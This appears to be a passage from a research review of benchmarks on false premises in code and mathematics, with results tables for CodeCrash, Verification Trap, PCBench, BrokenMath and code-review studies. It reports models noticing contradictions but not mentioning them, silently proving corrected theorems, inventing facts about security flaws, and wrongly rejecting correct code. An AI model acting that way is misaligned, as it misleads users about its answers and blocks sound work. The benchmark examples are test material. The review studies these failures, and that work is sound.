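The three reasoning models were almost perfect on the clean programs, and false print statements barely affected most of them. False comments did more damage, which Lam and colleagues attribute to the models still tending to treat comments as authoritative. Wrong hints affected some models much more than others. The table shows the LiveCodeBench results, with two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini that differ in how much the model reasons.

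| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss, false comments | Loss, wrong hints | Average tokens, clean | Average tokens, wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 12.3 | 19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 5.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 2.7 | 0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

For o3-mini, more reasoning halved the loss from false comments but increased the loss from wrong hints by almost nine points. Some of the high-effort runs reached the 20,000-token limit, which cut the model off before it could answer. But these runs averaged 3,767 tokens, so fewer than one in five can have reached the limit. At least nine points of the loss from wrong hints must have another cause. The model did not lack the ability, because it had answered all of these questions correctly without a hint.

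The hints barely reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B but more than doubled their token use. On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B wrote over 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues trace one of these failures. The model worked out the correct answer, −1, and then noticed a comment that gave the answer as 12. It tried to prove that 12 was right, but its own calculation kept contradicting this. It repeated the same steps, began enumerating possibilities by brute force and invented explanations for the difference. It ended by repeating "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

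Lam and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". They counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in one of these runs and found that the total grew roughly with the square of the run's length. The collapse affected fewer than one question in a hundred and appeared in only one of the three models. Extra token use is a more common problem. The collapse also shows that a model needs a rule for resolving the contradictions it detects. Here the rule is that the code, not the comments, determines the output. QwQ-32B had all the evidence it needed but did not apply that rule. A template could state it in one line, but CodeCrash includes no such prompt apart from the instruction to ignore comments, which Lam and colleagues tried only on ordinary models.

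### False sentences in the task description

CodeCrash alters existing programs, but a task description can also mislead a model that is writing a new one. Promptfoo's *Chain-of-Code Collapse* describes a 2025 framework that rewrites programming tasks without changing their logic. It turns a task into a story or a game, moves it to another subject, or rephrases it with negations, and measures how much a model's performance varies between versions. The models covered include Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rewrites test whether a model can recognize a task despite unfamiliar wording. They resemble CodeCrash's restructured code more than its false comments because the descriptions remain accurate.

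*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserts one false sentence into each task and leaves the rest unchanged, including the function the model must write and the hidden tests that check it. A typical false sentence states that an input list is sorted, as the comment in `largest` did. A control version of each task has a true but irrelevant sentence in place of the false one.

The experiment concerns a common way of improving generated code. A model writes 64 candidate programs for the same task. A verifier, which is also a language model, writes tests for the task, and the system selects the candidate that passes the most. This can work well if the tests expose the candidates' mistakes. But the verifier normally receives the same task description as the model that wrote the programs, so the false sentence in that description reaches both.

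A task counts as a trap if at least one of the 64 programs is correct but the system selects a wrong one. Traps add to the damage for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks.

| Share of tasks | Original description | With false sentence | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program is correct | 83.7% | 69.4% | −14.2 |
| At least one of 64 is correct | 90.5% | 84.0% | −6.5 |
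| Selected program is correct | 85.8% | 72.0% | −13.8 |
| Trap: a correct program exists but a wrong one is selected | 4.7% | 12.0% | +7.3 |

If a correct program exists, the system selects a correct one unless it falls into a trap. The 13.8-point loss therefore has two sources. Tasks where the model no longer wrote any correct program account for 6.5 points, and tasks where it wrote one but the system didn't select it account for the other 7.3.

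This was the largest loss among the 11 combinations of model and benchmark, and it is the figure He and colleagues give in their list of contributions. Pooled over all 11, the share of correct selected programs fell by 8.4 percentage points and the share of traps rose by 4.3, so about half of the drop came from selection. The share of correct programs fell and the share of traps rose in every combination, although the rise in traps was statistically significant in only four of them individually. In a separate test of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, traps increased at every size. The other models were GPT-4o-mini and an older DeepSeek coding model, so the study includes none of today's strongest systems.

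### How the tests inherit the false premise

If a list is wrongly described as sorted, the most useful test uses an unsorted list. He and colleagues counted how many of the verifier's list inputs were unsorted. The false sentence lowered that share from 40.6% to 21.8% for Qwen-32B on HumanEval+ and from 43.6% to 33.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the larger model followed it more closely. The irrelevant sentence made little difference, so the verifiers were responding to the false sentence's content, not just to the presence of an extra sentence.

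One HumanEval+ task asks whether exchanging numbers between two lists can make every number in the first list even. The program that the system selected finds the first even number in the second list and assumes that every number after it is also even. Suppose the lists are [1, 3] and [2, 5]. The second list has only one even number, so the correct answer is no, but the program counts two and answers yes. The verifier wrote no test that mixed odd and even numbers in a way that would expose this error. One of the 64 candidate programs checked every number, but it scored lower on the verifier's tests and the system rejected it.

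The shortcut would be wrong even if the lists were sorted, because [2, 5] is in ascending order. The false sentence seems to have encouraged a general assumption that the list was orderly, and the program relied on more than the sentence would justify. A reviewer who looked only for the premise "the list is sorted" could miss the faulty step.

He and colleagues then removed the false sentence from the verifier's prompt but kept the candidate programs that Qwen-7B had written from the false description. Traps fell by 2.9 percentage points with Qwen-7B as the verifier, 7.9 with Qwen-32B and 4.3 with GPT-4o-mini. The percentages fit a sample of 140 tasks, which would make these reductions 4, 11 and 6 tasks. Since the candidates were the same in both conditions, the improvement must have come from the verifier's tests.

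The missing tests do not explain every failure. He and colleagues tried to predict which tasks would become traps before running the hidden tests. A predictor that used only three simple measures of the verifier's tests, including the share that violated the false premise, was hardly better than chance. It ranked a random trap above a random other task 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding measures of how the candidates scored on the tests, and of which ones passed and failed together, raised this to 85%. The false sentence clearly makes the tests worse on average, but the number of unsorted lists in them is a poor guide to which tasks will fail.

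### More tests, or different evidence

When He and colleagues increased the number of tests the verifier wrote from 5 to 30, using the candidates from Qwen-7B, the rate of traps on HumanEval+ did not change. On MBPP, another set of short tasks, it fell by 2.6 points. A verifier working from the premise that the list is sorted tends to leave out the same cases however many tests it writes. If no test distinguishes a shortcut from a correct program, both receive the same score, and the system chooses whichever the model wrote first.

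They compared several other remedies for Qwen-7B on HumanEval+ with the false sentence in place:

| Remedy | Selected program correct | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.0% | +1.0 |
| More candidate programs | 76.7% | −0.4 |
| New candidates written to be robust | 77.7% | +0.7 |
| A rule that reduces the verifier's influence | 81.1% | +4.1 |
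| An auditor that does not rely on the premise | 81.8% | +4.7 |
| The same auditor with more computation | 82.4% | +5.4 |

The first three remedies leave the final choice to the original verifier, and they help little. Writing new candidates produced additional correct programs, but the verifier rarely selected them. The last three remedies change the evidence used to make that choice. The auditor checks how robust each candidate is while ignoring the false premise. With more computation, it restores accuracy to about the 82.1% that the original system reached without any false sentence.

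A correct program existed for 89.9% of these tasks, so the original system fell 12.8 percentage points short of a perfect selector. The auditor recovered 37% of this shortfall, and 42% with more computation. The percentages fit a sample of 148 tasks, which makes these gains only seven and eight tasks. He and colleagues describe their auditor as a simple design for testing the principle, and say that a better one might recover more.

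As with grounding, a second opinion helps to expose a false premise only if it doesn't depend on that premise. An experimenter who knows which sentence is false can ensure this by removing it from the verifier's prompt. In real use, anyone who knew that would correct the task description instead. An auditor that checks for general robustness is more practical because nobody has to identify the false sentence first. Its drawback is that it may rate programs higher for handling cases the task never needed.

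This also matters for the certificate template, because the same agent declares two patches equivalent and searches for a test that would distinguish them. If it has accepted a false statement about the inputs, it may overlook the cases that matter, just as the verifiers did. The template restricts the search to the project's existing tests, which should limit the problem. The template for code questions tells the agent to look for evidence of the opposite answer, but without a similar restriction.

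### What these benchmarks leave unmeasured

Neither CodeCrash nor *Verification Trap* gives a model a certificate template or asks it to list its premises, so neither tests whether such prompts make models more robust on code.

The closest available evidence is CodeCrash's comparison of direct answers with chain-of-thought. Lam and colleagues describe their chain-of-thought condition as explicit step-by-step execution, and it includes a worked example, so it partly resembles an execution trace. A reasonable first guess from the results is that tracing alone would help a good deal against a wrong answer in a hint, less against a false description of a step, and perhaps not at all against false text inside the lines that the model has to trace. A stricter format could do better if it made the model cite the code for every step, or worse if it let the model list the false text as a premise.

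*CoRE*, a benchmark by Gao, Peng and colleagues, tests whether models can identify the intermediate states of a running program, and whether they answer consistently about programs that are written differently but do the same thing. A model that gets the intermediate states wrong on code that contains no false statements will write unreliable traces whatever the prompt requires. A high score would not show that the model can ignore a false comment.

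CodeCrash would need little change to measure the gain. An experimenter could run its clean and altered programs with a template as well as with chain-of-thought, and record whether each false comment appears in the premise list and whether the model accepts or rejects it there. If adding a comment changes the answer but the list never mentions that comment, the case is like GPT-4o's. Counting these cases would show how common they are.

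## False premises in general questions and mathematics

Anyone who doubts a comment in a program can run the program to check it, but questions in ordinary language seldom come with such a test. Suppose a word problem states that Timothy owns three times as many pens as George, and later that he owns twice as many. George owns 18, Sarah owns half as many as Timothy, and the question is how many Sarah owns. The first statement gives 27 and the second gives 18. If a model picks one without mentioning the conflict, the user won't learn from the answer that the problem contradicts itself.

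Three instructions might help here, and they are easy to confuse. "Reason step by step" requires the model to show its work, which it can do by multiplying 18 by 3 and halving the result. "List your premises" makes the model write down both statements about Timothy but does not require it to say that they conflict. "Check whether the premises are true" requires it to judge the question before answering. Researchers have mostly tested this last instruction.

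### How PCBench plants errors

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, PCBench, from sound mathematics problems at three levels: grade-school word problems, questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, and hard olympiad problems. They used GPT-4.1 to insert four types of error, with 100 problems for each type at each level, or 1,200 in all.

| Planted error | Example |
|---|---|
| A premise that contradicts another | Timothy has three times, and also twice, as many pens as George |
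| A statement that contradicts what the premises imply | Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, and she used 182 yards |
| A mistake in a partial solution that the model must finish | Tommy caught 3 more fish than Darren, but the solution adds 5 |
| A mistake in a full solution, followed by a question about something else | The solution uses 60% of a tree instead of 80%, and the user asks why the last step multiplies by the price |

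In the yarn problem, the contradiction becomes apparent only after the reader calculates that a quarter of 364 is 91. In every case, though, the prompt contains enough information to find the error.

Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each answer identified and explained the specific flaw. In one problem, the partial solution gave 20% of $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 recalculated the discount as $15 and reached the right total, but its answer counted as a failure because it never mentioned the error. The catch rates below therefore measure how often models report errors, which is a stricter test than whether they avoid being misled.

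### What the instruction to check changes

The instruction to look for errors began "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering". The table gives the catch rates for all 15 models with and without this instruction. The last three columns show average answer length in tokens on the easiest problems.

| Model | Catch rate, unprompted | Catch rate, told to check | Length, sound problem | Length, flawed | Length, flawed and told to check |
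|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary models* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 311 | 543 | 560 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 219 | 304 | 444 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 195 | 219 | 278 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2% | 53.5% | 217 | 304 | 454 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7% | 70.0% | 255 | 347 | 522 |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.8% | 61.8% | 249 | 337 | 534 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.6% | 59.9% | 257 | 339 | 591 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | | |
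| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 414 | 669 | 494 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 956 | 2,590 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1,116 | 1,665 | 1,786 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 328 | 1,279 | 1,023 |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 331 | 782 | 664 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 70.1% | 1,529 | 3,629 | 1,776 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 32.4% | 60.5% | 1,310 | 3,039 | 1,770 |
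| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 26.8% | 57.2% | 1,573 | 3,735 | 2,517 |

The instruction raised the average catch rate from 26% to 66%. The rate for o4-mini rose from 4% to 74%, so that model could find most of the flaws but almost never reported them unless told to. In the published sample answers, DeepSeek-V3 mostly works through the problem in steps without being asked. The results without the instruction therefore reflect something close to ordinary chain-of-thought, and the gain comes from adding a check to it.

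Some of that gain may come from the hint that something is wrong. A model couldn't score by objecting to every problem, because the judge required it to identify the specific flaw. But nobody tested the instruction on the original, sound problems, so we don't know how many false alarms it causes.

Without the instruction to check, reasoning models caught about as many flaws on average as ordinary ones (26% against 25%). The fairest comparison is between the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised their catch rates by 6 to 11 points without the instruction, but when the models were told to check, it made almost no difference or slightly lowered the rates. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, caught half as many flaws without the instruction as its ordinary model, V3.

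### Flaws that models notice but do not report

Models caught direct contradictions most often and were less likely to catch contradictions that require an inference. DeepSeek-V3 caught more than 55% of the direct ones. Models did worst when they had to finish a flawed solution. Reasoning models did better than other models on the two types with mistakes in the solution steps. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse on harder problems, falling from about 48% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest, which was still the highest rate of any model.

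DeepSeek-R1's response to the yarn problem explains some of the low rates. In its reasoning, the model noted that a quarter of a skein and 182 yards contradict each other, checked several times, and considered a misprint. It then used the 182 yards and did not mention the conflict in its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that, more generally, reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

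All 15 models wrote longer answers to flawed problems than to sound ones, and o3-mini's were almost four times as long. The instruction to check made the non-reasoning models write even more, but seven of the eight reasoning models wrote less with it, and R1's answers shrank nearly to their normal length. Perhaps the instruction tells the model to report a contradiction, so it can stop trying to reconcile it. QwQ-32B had no such instruction when it got stuck in a loop over a false comment in CodeCrash.

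### Proofs of false theorems

A false theorem is harder to expose because the prompt usually contains nothing that contradicts it. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined or discarded each statement, leaving 504. For example, one task changed from proving that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root to proving that it has none.

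Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 did best but still offered a proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false versions (a correlation of −0.62), so ability seems to help more here than in PCBench. On the proof problems, GPT-5 also accepted fewer false versions of problems it had solved (21.5%) than of problems it had not (47.7%). GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better.

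Petrov and colleagues also told models to validate the problem before attempting it. This reduced false proofs, most of all for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34.1 points to about 36%. However, most of the improvement came from silent corrections, in which the model proved the true theorem without saying that the user's version was wrong. Those answers would count as failures on PCBench, and a user who skims the proof may believe that it establishes the false statement.

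When Petrov and colleagues inserted the false theorem into the conversation as if the model had written it earlier, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. A model could similarly become more likely to accept a false premise after copying it into its own numbered list, though nobody has tested that here. In another experiment, having an agent repeatedly check and revise its own proofs cut the rate by 12.5 points for Qwen3-4B, to 43.1%, and by 7.6 points for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

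### Questions that have no answer

Some questions contain no false statement but leave out essential information. For example, someone might ask how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, when the dose depends on it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, including some with false premises. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

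Two of these were reasoning models that other developers had made by training ordinary models further. They abstained 24% less on average than the originals, even on mathematics and science. Allowing one of them to reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out.

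This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results, where thinking raised the unprompted catch rate. The type of flaw may explain the difference. A calculation can run into a contradiction, but when information is missing, a model can simply guess it. Kirichenko and colleagues saw models invent the missing details.

Both kinds of model abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) described when not to answer. The prompt did not significantly lower precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. This is encouraging, but precision depends on how many of the test questions are unanswerable, so it doesn't show how often such a prompt would block a sound question in ordinary use.

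### Checking a premise against a source

Telling a model to check a premise does not give it facts it lacks. In *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore consult an outside source before the model answers. GPT-4o-mini first rewrites the question in logical form, as a relation between two things. For example, a question about whether a film received a particular Oscar nomination becomes `Nominated(film, award)`, with the actual names filled in.

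A search program then looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things and the relation between them. Next, a language model checks whether the match conflicts with the question. If it does, the program adds a note that the question contains a false premise, and the answering model receives both.

The table compares two ways to detect false premises, asking the model directly and running a simple search, using either the original wording or the logical form. The first dataset contains yes-or-no questions about the arts. CREAK and FEVER contain factual claims.

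| Dataset | Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts questions | Ask the model | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Arts questions | Search, original wording | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Arts questions | Search, logical form | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| CREAK | Ask the model | 72.5% | 10.3% |
| CREAK | Search, original wording | 62.3% | 13.2% |
| CREAK | Search, logical form | 88.4% | 7.4% |
| FEVER | Search, original wording | 96.1% | 38.8% |
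| FEVER | Search, logical form | 94.1% | 16.3% |

On the first two datasets, giving the model evidence alone caught fewer false premises than simply asking it. Adding the logical form raised the catch rate and lowered false alarms. On FEVER, it cut false alarms by more than half while catching almost as many false premises. A more elaborate search that retrieves connected groups of facts reached 94.4% on the arts questions. On CREAK, adding the logical form to that search raised the catch rate from 24.6% to 92.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 7.4% to 16.2%.

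These results are the best sign so far that stating a premise explicitly makes it easier to check. They don't show that stating it helps by itself, because the logical form always came with retrieved evidence. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 105 arts questions, only 15 of which have sound premises, so the fall in false alarms from 20.0% to 13.3% is a difference of one question.

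Across six models, the full method modestly raised average final-answer accuracy on the arts questions, from 88.9% with no help to 92.1%, a gain of about three questions. A bare warning that the question might contain a false premise raised the average only to 89.4%, and it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 92.4% to 86.7%. Qin and colleagues suggest that such a warning makes models too cautious about sound questions. A model could also score well on this test by being suspicious of every question. If the test used the same 105 questions, always answering "No" would have scored 85.7%.

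### False premises about images

In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generated questions about photographs. Each question assumes something true or false about the photograph and then asks about something else. The premises fall into 13 types, including whether an object is present, spatial relations and common sense.

Their published scores include overall accuracy and two measures of precision, but no catch rate. If half the questions have a false premise, which is consistent with all the scores, the four existing models have catch rates of about 31% to 64% and false-alarm rates of 6% to 19%. Further training raised the catch rate of the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from about 64% to 70% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 12% to 11%. The trained model analyses the image and the question before answering, and its training rewarded coherent reasoning. Because the format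 and the training changed together, the result cannot show what effect a prompt asking for the same analysis would have without the further training.

### False alarms on true statements

A model can score well on a test that contains only false statements by calling every statement false. BrokenArXiv, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), is such a test. Its statements are plausible variants of results in new research papers, and only the new results show that they are false. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small reasoning model to judge whether mathematical statements are true. Its score on one version of BrokenArXiv rose from 40% to 87%, but they warn that a model could make such a gain just by answering "false" more often.

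On a balanced set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the model caught 79% of the false statements, up from 38%, but it also rejected 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5%. At those higher rates, if 50 of every 1,000 statements were false, only about one rejection in 13 would be correct.

False alarms appear to have risen because the model gave more verdicts after training. Before training, it ran out of room and gave no verdict on 38% of the statements, so it could not raise false alarms on them. The published figures imply that, among true statements that did get a verdict, the share it rejected fell from about 65% to 52%. Its judgment improved, but not nearly enough for a useful filter. This result came from training, and prompting a model to check statements might affect false alarms differently. Still, it shows how misleading PCBench's catch rates could be without a matching test on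 its sound problems.

### The untested instruction

The table shows which of the three instructions each study tested.

| Study | Reason step by step | List the premises | Check the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Thinking on against thinking off | No | Yes |
| Petrov and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Reasoning models against ordinary ones | No | Partly, as advice on when not to answer |
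| Qin and colleagues | No | Partly, as one claim in logical form | Yes, as a question and as a warning |
| *Judge Before Answer* | Only together with training | No | Only together with training |

None of these studies compares a plain list of premises with chain-of-thought, and none uses the certificate template. PCBench comes close unintentionally, because GPT-4.1 listed the premises of some problems to plant errors in them. A simple experiment would be to give the tested models the same listing prompt.

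The benefit of listing premises would probably depend on the flaw. A list would put Timothy's two ratios next to each other, which might be enough to reveal the flaw. The yarn problem would also need a calculation. Listing would do little against a false theorem, since the model would only copy the statement it has to prove. A list can also omit the premise that matters most. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a manual audit of eight model-written proofs, each of which relied on at least one unsupported premise that the model had introduced. In one proof that premise was only implicit, and an automatic premise audit missed it.

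## Whether the written premises are true

To find out how often written premises are false, Hu and colleagues had two security experts compare them with the code one at a time. The premises came from explanations by four models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had read 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a function with a use-after-free flaw and the same function after the fix. They decided whether each function was vulnerable and explained why in free-form chain-of-thought.

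The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the paper's table, they called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs. They named the correct type of flaw for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

### False claims about the world outside the code

Hu and colleagues report that 55% to 61% of claims were factually wrong when they cited outside knowledge, such as a bug report, a convention, or an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. This result mostly describes Sonnet 5, which cited such knowledge in 44% of its answers. Of those claims, 61% were wrong. The other three models cited outside knowledge in at most 2% of answers, too few to calculate a rate.

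The abstract claims more broadly that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable statements. The published percentages barely reach that figure even for Sonnet 5. If each Sonnet 5 answer that cited outside knowledge made just one claim from it, about 27% of the model's answers contained a false claim. At most another 34% relied on something that nobody could verify from the code provided. For the other three models, these two groups together make up no more than 28% of answers.

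Some of the experts' labels are also debatable. In one example, Sonnet 5 cited a CVE entry that Hu and colleagues say describes a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. But reference-counting mistakes are a common cause of use-after-free flaws, because the program may free memory that something still refers to.

The unverifiable claims are a more general problem, since all four models made them, in 19% to 34% of their answers. The supposed Linux kernel convention described earlier is one such claim.

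### A record that a program can check

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to have the model fill in a structured record of its reasoning instead of writing prose. Like the certificate template, the record requires a trace, but its entries go into fixed fields that a program can read. For memory flaws, the record marks each piece of memory as null, allocated or freed, so a program can recognise a use-after-free as an access to memory marked as freed.

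In the first block, the model lists the relevant variables, their initial states, the operations on them and any pointers that refer to the same memory. In the second, it lists the possible paths through the function and records, step by step, how each operation changes a state. In the third, it states which types of flaw are present, and in the fourth, it gives the verdict.

Eight checks then compare the record with the code and with itself. To measure how well the checks work, Hu and colleagues planted flaws in records that had passed the audit or had only minor faults, for example by deleting a step or reversing the verdict. The ranges below cover five types of flaw.

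| Question | Who checks | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does the list of variables and operations match the code? | Program | 53–68% |
| Does a claim rest on an unsupported assumption? | GPT-4.1 | 20–47% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 41–55% |
| | Mistral Large | 90–100% |
| Does every step belong to a declared path? | Program | 100% |
| Does any evidence come from code that can never run? | Program | 44–91% |
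| Does the trace skip a listed operation? | Program | 59–71% |
| Does each change of state fit the operation and its place in the code? | Program | 100% |
| Do pointers to the same memory share a state? | GPT-4.1 | 17–33% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 17–83% |
| | Mistral Large | 50–100% |
| Does the verdict agree with the record? | Mostly program | 100% |

Three of these checks apply to the cache function whose stale comment misled the model. The first shows that the record omits the two places where the code frees memory and the later read of that memory. The second should flag the claim that the helper frees the entry, because only the comment supports it. The check on changes of state rejects the change from allocated to freed, because no code shows the helper freeing the entry.

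The perfect scores come mostly from simple rules about how the entries fit together. Unsupported assumptions are closer to the problem of false premises, and detecting them takes a language model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 missed about half or more of the planted assumptions. Mistral Large caught at least nine in ten and wrongly flagged at most 12% of records that contained some other planted error. Hu and colleagues still don't consider this check reliable. When they had Mistral perform all eight checks, its false alarm rate rose to as much as 26% on some of the other checks.

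### What the record improved

The record makes errors easier to locate, but Hu and colleagues did not show that it improves the verdicts, since they did not compare accuracy with and without it. Verdicts with flawed records were also no more likely to be wrong. The check on changes of state failed for 39% of records with correct verdicts and 39% of those with wrong ones. The check that the verdict agrees with the record failed for 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the audit to filter out false reports of flaws, but at these rates a filter would discard correct verdicts about as often as wrong ones.

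The audit also covered 103 safe functions that all six models in the main test had called vulnerable, and it found a reasoning error in 98% of these cases. However, the paper's comparison with another judge implies that the audit flagged at least 91% of all records, so a flag is little help in judging any particular record.

The audit looks much better when compared with a language model that judges free-form explanations, which missed 87% of the errors the audit found, according to Hu and colleagues. No expert confirmed the errors in this larger test, so the figure measures disagreement between the two methods. Some of the errors could also occur only in a form. For example, a step may refer to a path that the record never declared, or the first block may leave out a variable that the model handled correctly. A prose explanation of the same function need not contain a corresponding mistake.

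Missing code caused a different kind of error. The models reported a failure to release a resource, such as an open file, almost as often in functions without this flaw (73%) as in functions with it (75%). The code that releases the resource may lie outside the excerpt, and the models tended to assume that it didn't exist. Some records also contained release operations that appear nowhere in the source. A form that requires an entry for every step might encourage such inventions, though Hu and colleagues did not test this.

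### When a request for reasons changes the verdict

Asking a model to justify its answer can change the answer. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its task description. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another for a verdict and an explanation, and a third for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the results on HumanEval's 164 tasks.

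| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | + explanation | + explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | + explanation | + explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
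| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o changed the most. When it also had to explain and fix the code, it accepted four fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, it wrongly rejected 451 of about 513 correct programs, up from 184, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

Asking for an explanation but no fix had mixed effects. Mistral rejected less correct code on both sets, but it also accepted more buggy code. When also asked for a fix, all five models rejected more correct code than when they gave only a verdict. The newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

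Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first. A language model writes its text in order, so the explanation came too late to influence the verdict, and the request for an explanation must itself have made the difference. In the longest prompt, they also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was "no", which may have suggested that "no" was expected. The certificate template, which puts the conclusion last, reduced false alarms in Ugare and Chandra's comparison. Jin and Chen's results show that a prompt designed to make a reviewer more careful can greatly increase its false alarms, but they don't show that reasoning before a verdict makes a model too strict.

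Jin and Chen classified the explanations for 4,190 false rejections across all models. In 48%, the model claimed that the program had a logic error, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model rejected the program for breaking a requirement that the task description never mentioned. In these cases the false premise came from the model, so a list of premises copied from the description would not contain it.

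The explanations were also imperfect when the models correctly rejected buggy code. They described the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks, but named the right category of cause in only 38% to 75%. The second range probably understates how well the models diagnosed the bugs. In one example, a function that counts digits stopped its loop when a number reached 12 instead of 0. The explanation identified the faulty condition and gave the correct value, but called the problem missing logic. GPT-4o, which acted as judge, marked this a mismatch because the official category was a wrong value.

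Jin and Chen also tried to correct the false alarms by running code. If a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on tests. If both passed and behaved the same way, they changed the verdict to accept. The average false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16%. But the correction relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a reviewer who had such tests would need a model's opinion much less.

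### Organised evidence and checked evidence

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with patches written by coding agents. Reviewers could accept a patch, reject it or mark it as uncertain. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 each reviewed 61 correct patches with two kinds of evidence.

In the structured condition, a separate pipeline assembled a packet for the reviewer. It contained the changed code, a list of requirements with notes on whether the patch seemed to meet them, and warnings about possible problems. Nobody had checked the notes. The packet for one correct PHP patch included a warning that the patch changed a test file, a list of test commands that had failed because the testing tool was not installed, and advice that missing validation "should prevent confident accept".

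The grounded condition left out the unchecked notes and added the results of the project's official tests. The results for the PHP patch took up two lines and showed that the tests for the bug had passed and the tests for existing behaviour still passed.

| Reviewer | Correct patches accepted, structured | Correct patches accepted, grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 61 | 49 of 61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 of 61 | 61 of 61 |
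| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 61 | 61 of 61 |

In the structured condition, many of the patches that were not accepted were marked uncertain rather than rejected. GPT-4.1 marked 40 patches uncertain and rejected 14, whereas Llama rejected 37. Uncertainty was a reasonable response because the packet included advice against confident acceptance.

The grounded results are an upper bound because the official tests also determined which patches counted as correct. The prompt instructed the reviewer to accept a patch if the tests had passed and it saw no other serious problem, so the reviewer had little to do except read the result. In ordinary use, nobody has these tests. Even with the test results, Llama rejected ten correct patches. In the cases that Guo and colleagues examined, it wrote that the tests had failed and cited the line stating that they had passed.

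These 61 patches can reveal false alarms but not missed defects. On a smaller set that included defective patches, GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects when given the patch alone, and raised almost no false alarms. With the structured packet, it caught 91% but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. As with the longer prompts in Jin and Chen's experiment, the extra material made the reviewer stricter without making it much better at telling good code from bad. When given official test results for 122 other patches, GPT-4.1 classified every one correctly.

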